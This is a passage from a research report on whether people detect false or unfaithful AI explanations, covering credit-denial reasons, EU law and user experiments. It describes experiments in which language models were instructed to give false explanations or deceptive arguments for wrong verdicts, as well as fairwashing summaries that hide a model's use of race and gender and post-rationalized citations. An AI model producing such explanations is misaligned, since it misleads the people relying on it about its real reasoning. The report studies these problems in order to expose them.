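The applicant can't learn directly from either comparison how to get the loan. If the pass mark is 11, the barely approved applicant's score, this applicant would pass by lowering their debt ratio to 5% or by waiting another three years and eight months. An applicant given only "length of credit history" as the reason may wait without realizing that paying off debt would also work.

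If a model uses only two factors, the lender can list both. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. If a model uses 200 factors, the choice of reference can determine which four the applicant sees. A lender could even try several references and keep the one that produced the least embarrassing list. Like fairwashing, this would be hard to detect from a single notice, and here every listed reason would be a factor that did lower the applicant's score.

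### Why explanation methods disagree

The formula above adds a separate contribution for each factor, so the points lost on each are clear once the lender has chosen a reference. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a model deducts 10 points only if an applicant has both less than five years of history and a debt ratio above 50%. The refused applicant meets both conditions, and the reference applicant meets neither.

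One method starts from the refused applicant and corrects one factor at a time. Correcting either factor restores all 10 points, so the method assigns 10 points to each, although the total loss is only 10. Another method starts from the reference applicant and worsens one factor at a time. Neither change has an effect by itself, so this method assigns 0 to each. SHAP averages each factor's effect over the orders in which the factors could change, and assigns 5 to each. All three calculations correctly describe the same model.

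In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared six explanation methods on four datasets, one of which contained German credit records. The methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most, in what order, and whether a factor raised or lowered the result. The data scientists often settled these disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

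Later that year, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju offered a reason why such methods disagree in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They showed that eight popular methods all approximate the original model with a simpler one, but each over a different range of inputs around the case in question. No method can be the best for every range, so two methods can disagree without either containing a mistake. Agreement doesn't show that both are right, since they may use the same unsuitable reference.

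FinRegLab, a research organization that studies financial technology, worked with Stanford researchers to test tools that lenders might buy for this purpose. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) covers tools from seven companies. Some of them reliably identified factors that drove a model's refusals, which suggests that lenders that want to use complex models can meet the CFPB's demand to check their approximations. But no tool did best on every test, so a lender that buys a well-known one still has to do the check.

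One way to check the tool's explanation is to give the refused applicant the reference applicant's values for the four factors the tool named, and run the model again. If the tool named the right factors, the score should rise more than it does after the same change to four other factors. This would expose a tool that named irrelevant factors, but it can't show which reference the lender should have used, because the test uses the reference already chosen.

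None of this shows how often the notices sent to applicants give false reasons. To measure that, a regulator would have to rerun lenders' models on a sample of real refusals and compare the results with the notices.

### What EU law requires

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided this, and the question of what it had to tell her went to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

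In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise, transparent and intelligible, as quoted in Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that sending her a complex formula or an algorithm would not be enough. The ruling requires an explanation to be both true and understandable, and a formula would be faithful but of no use to most customers.

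The Court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It could tell the applicant in the example, "With a debt ratio of 5%, you would have got the loan." This statement doesn't depend on a reference applicant, and anyone with access to the model can check it. The company could still choose which change to mention, as the bank that favoured one demographic group did when it mentioned only income.

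If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests of both sides. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a review behind closed doors. The review can give the court or authority access to internal information that the customer can't see.

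Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a second right, which lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right applies even when a human makes the final decision, whereas the relevant GDPR rules concern solely automated decisions.

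The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this account it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that no system is high-risk, and therefore covered by Article 86, until December 2027.

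The two EU rules also differ in how directly they require an accurate explanation. The Court's words "actually applied" rule out an invented procedure. Article 86 doesn't use the word "accurate", though an explanation that misstated the main elements of a decision could hardly count as explaining them. Neither rule specifies a reference applicant, an explanation method or an acceptable rate of error. A European lender could therefore tell the applicant in the example that either credit history or debt mattered most, and both explanations would describe a procedure it had actually applied.

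## Experiments on whether users notice a false explanation

A false reason in a refusal letter would do less harm if applicants could tell that it was false. Experimenters test this by showing some participants an empty or false explanation and others a genuine one or none. Most experiments compare how much each group trusts the answer or the system, and few ask directly whether anyone noticed. Equal trust can therefore mean that people missed the falsehood or that they noticed and didn't mind.

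### Reasons without content

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment at a copying machine in a New York university library. A stranger approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", and the rest heard "because I have to make copies", which sounds like a reason but adds nothing, since everyone at a copier has to make copies. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information, after the placebo.

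The favour counted as small if the stranger had fewer pages than the person at the machine. The shares who agreed were:

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond out of habit to the form of a reason when little is at stake, but pay attention to its content when agreeing would inconvenience them.

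The data from this famous experiment are weak. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) points out that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50% when both sizes of favour are combined. This difference of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of 11, so it could easily be chance. For small favours the difference is larger, 33 points with a standard error of 14, but this is one of many comparisons the researchers could have picked. One of the two experimenters also knew what result to expect.

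Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the copier experiment with different reasons, which makes it only a partial replication, and did not get the same result. People agreed less often when the stranger said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the content. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the popular version of their finding, in which any reason works as well as a good one.

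### Empty explanations in an app

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested such explanations in an app that recommends meals. The researchers asked 30 people with an IT background to plan a diet for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

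Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw fuller ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and showed how certain the system was about each recommendation.

| Participants (out of 10) who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
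| Felt they understood how it had processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood the algorithm after reading explanations that revealed nothing about it. But groups of ten are too small to establish much, and Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically. If explanations had no effect on the choice of lunch, all four salads chosen in the first two groups would still fall in a single group about 9% of the time. One of the explanations also had some content, because it promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

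The fuller explanations were also false, because the app was a mock-up with fixed screens and no algorithm had calculated anything from the mother's details. Participants trusted these explanations at least as much as the empty ones, and had no way to discover that the calculations had never happened.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare a new explanation with an empty one as well as with no explanation. Otherwise they can't tell whether its content had any effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with explanations written by a language model. Participants classified the size of a prediction error. All saw the input data and the SHAP values for the prediction. Some also read an explanation of the case they were classifying, and others read one that the language model had written for a different case.

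| Explanation | Correct classifications | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for a different case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither explanation significantly improved accuracy. The matching explanation clearly raised participants' confidence, while the increase with the mismatched one fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). The difference in confidence between the two wasn't significant. This is worrying because participants could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the text with the figures on the same screen. The experiment doesn't show how many did, and people who skipped the text would have produced similar results.

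In a much larger experiment on AI search, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 812 people a general introduction to the technology, adapted from Google's own, which mentioned that "high-quality web results" support the answers. On average, it had no effect on how much they trusted the answers. This may be because the introduction gave no reason for any particular answer, unlike a sentence such as "because the algorithm calculated it", which seems to have raised trust.

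### False reasons, alone and side by side

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberately false explanations. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine that they were news reporters using AI assistants to help with headlines. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the headlines under 11 different sets of instructions. Some responses contained only a headline, and some gave a reason before or after it. One kind said only that the model had thought carefully. For two other kinds, the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation.

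Participants first rated each response on its own, from 1 to 5, for whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. Most ratings were favourable, and the average was close to 4. None of the three ratings differed significantly between kinds of response (p = 0.60 for trust), so participants trusted assistants that gave deliberately false reasons about as much as the others.

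The participants then saw groups of responses side by side and ranked them by trustworthiness. This time the differences were clear, and participants ranked the false explanations below the genuine ones, whether or not the model had also received earlier articles by the same author. Among the responses written without those articles, nearly all the differences were too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.0000001). The false explanations still ranked above the response that only claimed careful thought and gave no reason.

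The experiment doesn't quite show that people can detect a false explanation once they have something to compare it with. Ranking forces people to choose even when they hardly care, so it reveals preferences too weak to affect a rating. The false explanations may also have ranked lower because they read worse. Participants said irrelevant information made them trust a response less, and a model that has to invent a false reason may well include some.

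Nobody checked whether the genuine explanations were faithful either. They were self-explanations, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these may not reflect what the model did. The experiment therefore compared explanations the model was told to falsify with explanations it wasn't told to falsify, and both groups may have contained false ones.

The ratings are more relevant to products, which normally show one explanation at a time. The conditions also made a difference easier to notice, since each participant saw many responses in a row and could have compared them from memory. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations lead people to accept wrong answers. They take Sharma's result as a sign that self-reported trust doesn't track an explanation's quality.

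### A summary without race or gender

Participants in Sharma's experiment had little at stake and no special knowledge. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) recruited law students who knew something about bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. They first asked 47 students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and they unanimously rejected race and gender.

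Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two facts the students wanted. They also wrote three summaries of the model as lists of if-then rules, each of which agreed with almost all of its predictions. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to put it to use:

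| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| A summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| A summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| A summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% amounts to about two people. The gap between the summaries with and without race and gender is much harder to attribute to chance. Leaving out race and gender was enough to make most students trust a model they would otherwise have rejected, and the researchers may not have needed to add the respectable facts. Similarly, Ms Hale's insurer could make its tool look fair just by leaving out her postcode.

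The students weren't careless, since a summary that agrees with a model 98% of the time looks like good evidence about the model, and nothing on the page suggested otherwise. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes, but the warning gave them no way to learn the causes. A summary can match a model's predictions and still name the wrong facts, as in Rudin's example of the copied model. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even when the summary and the model agree about every defendant.

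The remaining six students could question the explanation software, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the other students lacked information more than they lacked judgement.

### Broken and irrelevant links

A false citation should be easier to notice than a false summary, because the reader can open the link. Li and Aral tested this in 2024 with 4,927 American adults. Participants read the answers Google's AI had given to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. After each answer, they rated its accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

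One group of 785 people saw the answers with links to sources, and another group of 814 saw the same answers without links. The links raised trust by 0.091 points, a small but statistically significant gain. By topic, the gain was significant for only three of the nine questions. Willingness to share the answer with a friend rose by 0.121 points.

To test false citations, Li and Aral replaced one link in each of seven answers with a bad one. The bad link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. They left out the other two answers because Google's references for them were already faulty. Each person in the group with links saw some answers with a bad link and some without.

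A bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Broken and irrelevant links gave similar results, though the estimate for irrelevant ones is very imprecise. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust whether or not they are valid.

The data fit that conclusion but don't rule out a modest penalty. Given the uncertainty around the 0.021, the loss could be about 0.05 points, half of what the links had added. The test was also mild, because each altered answer kept its other links, so someone who opened one may have landed on a good page. And since the text of the answer was the same in both versions, a reader who found a broken link could reasonably still believe the answer.

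Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each question and clicked 0.33 times more. To test whether people were checking the sources, at least at first, when they were most attentive, the researchers looked at those whose first answer contained a bad link. These people did not trust that answer or later ones significantly less. The click count included clicks on the rating scales, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source.

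### Random citations and people who check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded checking more directly in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. The citations were relevant web pages in some groups and, in others, random pages that the system had found for earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the page's address.

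Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for one citation and 8.17 for five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points and that random ones were worth 0.268 points less than relevant ones. A random citation would therefore still add about 0.13 points:

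0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random. Their evidence is weak, because each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, and they don't test whether the 0.126 differs from zero. They also treat each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

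Participants checked at least one citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Fewer than half of the people who saw citations ever checked one. People were more likely to check when each answer had five citations instead of one; 59 of 101 people did so at least once, compared with 24 of 96. The low rate is in line with how seldom people click the links in Google's AI summaries, although checking a citation by moving the mouse takes less effort than opening a page.

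When people did check a random citation, the benefit disappeared. These answers averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below answers without citations. This suggests that people who looked could tell something was wrong, or at least that the citation no longer reassured them. But people who check may have been doubtful to begin with. Ding and colleagues expected this because, in theory, trusting someone means not monitoring them, and they found that lower trust went along with more checking. The experiment can't separate the doubts that led people to check from those that checking raised.

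Checking can't explain why random citations did worse overall, either. If checking a random citation lowered an answer's rating from about 8.2 to 7.55, and this happened with a tenth of the answers, the average would fall by only about 0.06 points, not 0.27. People who never moved the mouse over a citation couldn't know it was random. They may have differed by chance from the people with relevant citations, or asked different questions. A lasting loss of trust after one bad citation is an unlikely explanation, because Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in people's ratings of later answers.

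### Why readers are badly placed to notice

Both citation experiments varied whether the cited page was relevant or existed, but not whether the model had used it. Even the relevant citations in Ding's experiment were post-rationalized, because a web search found them after the chatbot had written its answer. Participants who checked them would have found suitable pages and no sign that the citations had been added afterward.

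Because of how these products are designed, readers cannot see what caused an answer. The bouncer proof showed this for a single decision, and no experiment on users is needed to establish it. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment illustrates the problem, and the results from their six students give a first hint of what more access could do.

False explanations also seem harder to notice when people see them one at a time. Of these experiments, only Sharma's tests this directly, by asking the same people to judge responses both alone and together. The false explanations may also have been less well written, so the experiment shows that comparison helps people notice differences in the text, but is only indirect evidence that it helps them notice falsehood.

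The idea that readers judge an explanation by how well it reads is mostly inference, because none of these experiments varied the quality of an explanation's writing while keeping its faithfulness fixed. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) provides related evidence. Participants saw an image classifier that explained its decisions, and they significantly underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human.

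So people do react to the content of explanations, but they judge it by whether it makes sense to them. This puts faithful explanations at a disadvantage when a model reasons strangely. Suppose a model recognizes boats by the water around them. A false explanation that highlights the hull would make more sense to users than a faithful one that highlights the water.

Readers may also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), people without technical training read explanations of individual decisions and formed an idea of how the AI worked. They felt they understood it less well once the researchers tested their understanding. Ordinary products don't test users this way, so someone who feels they have understood an empty explanation has little reason to reconsider.

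A more direct test could use the hint method described earlier. Researchers would collect answers that a model changed because of a hint and write two explanations for each, one that mentions the hint and one that doesn't. The two would match in length and style, so that differences in the writing couldn't help or mislead readers. Each participant would read one explanation and estimate how likely it is to leave out something that changed the answer. If the estimates were the same for both kinds of explanation, readers would have failed to detect the missing cause.

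## Experiments on decisions made with AI explanations

People's stated trust in an assistant may not match how they act on its answers, so experiments on decisions record what people do. Experimenters show people some right and some wrong answers and count how many of each they accept. An explanation helps people judge the answers if it raises acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. If it raises both equally, it only makes the AI more persuasive.

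### Automation bias before chatbots

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments during a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

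Doctors make similar mistakes. In a 2012 review of software that advises clinicians, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

An alarm gives little more than an instruction, whereas a language model usually adds reasons. Those reasons could make wrong advice easier to spot, because the reader has more to check, or they could make it easier to accept.

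### Agreement with right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is largely the source of the finding that explanations make people agree with an AI whether or not it is right. Earlier experiments had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those experiments was much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, and the AI did so 87.0% of the time. People with the AI's help reached 74.6%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

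In such an experiment, an explanation can improve accuracy just by making people agree more often. When there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one, the effect is:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × rise in acceptance of right advice) − (share that is wrong × rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI is right 87% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points, even though they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change.

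Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI models that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two tasks, participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people, who earned bonuses for accuracy.

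For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Showing them the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone, and adding an explanation gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence on any of the three tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for the book reviews, an explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the AI's mistakes on the book reviews because most people working alone got those reviews right. The paper's summary says that explanations increased acceptance of the AI's answer "regardless of its correctness",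 which is broader than its results support.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Doctors and nurses know more about their task than people recruited online, so they might make better use of an explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a trial published in JAMA, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the trial assigned 226 hospital clinicians in the United States to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

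Each clinician assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray the model had relied on.

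Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations revealed problems with the biased predictions by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which is a sign of age rather than pneumonia. Yet the biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 points, and adding explanations raised it by only about 2, an improvement that was not statistically significant.

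Here the explanation pointed to a real fault in the model, and most of the harm remained. But the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. A busy clinician also has to work out what a highlighted patch of bone means. A sentence saying that the model was treating old age as evidence of pneumonia might have worked better, but the trial didn't test one.

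Other medical experiments have found little benefit from image explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

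*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but its experiment used only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such cases, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often improves their accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether explanations would help clinicians reject bad advice.

### Clinical advice from language models

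Trials with language models have mostly tested the advice as a whole. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered questions about urgency, risk and treatment. They could change their answers after reading advice from GPT-4, and their accuracy improved. The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the gain may have come from the second chance to answer.

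In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested wrong advice directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI.

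This is good evidence that wrong advice from a language model can mislead trained doctors. It doesn't show how much the model's reasoning contributed, because both groups read that reasoning along with its diagnosis.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

To measure that contribution, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

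| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations raised agreement with both. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper doesn't report this difference as significant.

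Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, and 27.6% if there was one. Participants' confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 without an explanation to 5.47 with one, on a seven-point scale.

Sources alone had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Links mainly reassured readers in experiments that measured trust, but here they also helped some readers reject an answer. Kim and colleagues had checked that the pages were real and relevant, and they were usually accurate, so they could contradict Theta's mistakes. Broken or irrelevant links would presumably not have helped.

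Still, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly only 37.0% of the time if they opened at least one source, and 24.2% if they opened none. Those who opened sources may have been more careful anyway.

Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write Theta's explanations, then gave Perplexity the same prompts and attached three of Perplexity's sources to ChatGPT's text. The citations were therefore post-rationalized, since the sources had played no part in producing the text, but they still helped people judge the answers.

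Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations were contradictory, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. This comparison is less reliable than the others, because only three of the twelve questions had contradictory explanations and those questions may have differed in other ways.

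### Explanations that argue for a false verdict

An explanation can also be used to mislead people on purpose. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with true and false news headlines. In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read an AI's verdict on each one, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. About half of the participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

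Danry and colleagues call an explanation deceptive if it argues for a wrong verdict. One false headline said the healthcare organization Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said the headline was true and described a bus tour to publicize a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

By the paper's estimates, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation strengthened these effects considerably, by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, though most of the total effect came from the verdict. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

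The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because ratings could move further toward the wrong answer than toward the right one. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one.

Faulty logic weakened some of the deceptive explanations. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation wouldn't have proved the verdict even if it were true. Danry and colleagues take this as a reason to teach people logic. But they found no significant effect for true headlines, and a deceptive explanation can be logical if it starts from a false premise.

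An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also included 610 people who rated trivia. One of its examples has the labels reversed. It classes "The black box in a plane is black" as true and GPT-3's explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The mistake doesn't affect the published results, which leave out the trivia, but it is a reason for some caution about the labels, which the researchers assigned themselves.

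### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation that language-model products show users. They gave people hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow much of an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem.

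Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, for which a second model, DeepSeek-V3, had to argue that the answer was correct
- the answer with a summary of R1's chain of thought by another model, GPT-4o-mini
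- the answer with R1's full chain of thought
- the answer with arguments by DeepSeek-V3 both for and against it

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

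The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted everything, or who guessed, would score 0.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusions that only the two-sided arguments really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. The full chain of thought helped people tell the difference as well as the two-sided arguments did. It raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones practically unchanged. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, although Palod and colleagues say only the two-sided arguments had this effect. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than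 4 points.

The paper's results for "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, are consistent with this. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. With explanations, it ranged from 40.9% for the two-sided arguments to 43.9% for the one-sided ones. The paper says that chains of thought and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but its table shows lower false trust for both.

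The paper gives no significance tests or confidence intervals for these results, and each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the fall in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% would have a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the fall itself. The difference between two figures in the last column would have a standard error of about 10 points. But each person made eight judgements, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The experiment therefore can't establish which kind of explanation is best, or even that any of them improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

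The two-sided arguments were best at getting people to reject wrong answers, which matters most when accepting one would do serious harm. But if the AI is usually right, making people more doubtful can lower their accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. By the formula above, the one-sided explanation would raise their accuracy by about 12 points over the answer alone, the full chain of thought by 13 and the two-sided arguments by 7. These aren't forecasts, because people would probably learn to accept more answers from such an AI, but they show how much the ranking depends on how often the AI is wrong, which was half the time in the experiment.

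The full chain of thought may have helped partly because it was hard to follow. When people said it hadn't helped them understand how the AI got its answer, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. When they said it had helped, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. Palod and colleagues don't count the first result in favour of the explanation, because people were reacting to its poor quality. But if chains of thought tend to be more confused when the answer is wrong, the confusion is useful evidence, and a well-written summary may remove it.

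People who said they couldn't solve a problem, and so depended most on the AI, also did best with the full chain of thought. They judged 58.9% of answers correctly with it, compared with 56.7% with the two-sided arguments and 46.7% with the answer alone. These groups are even smaller, so the order could easily be due to chance.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

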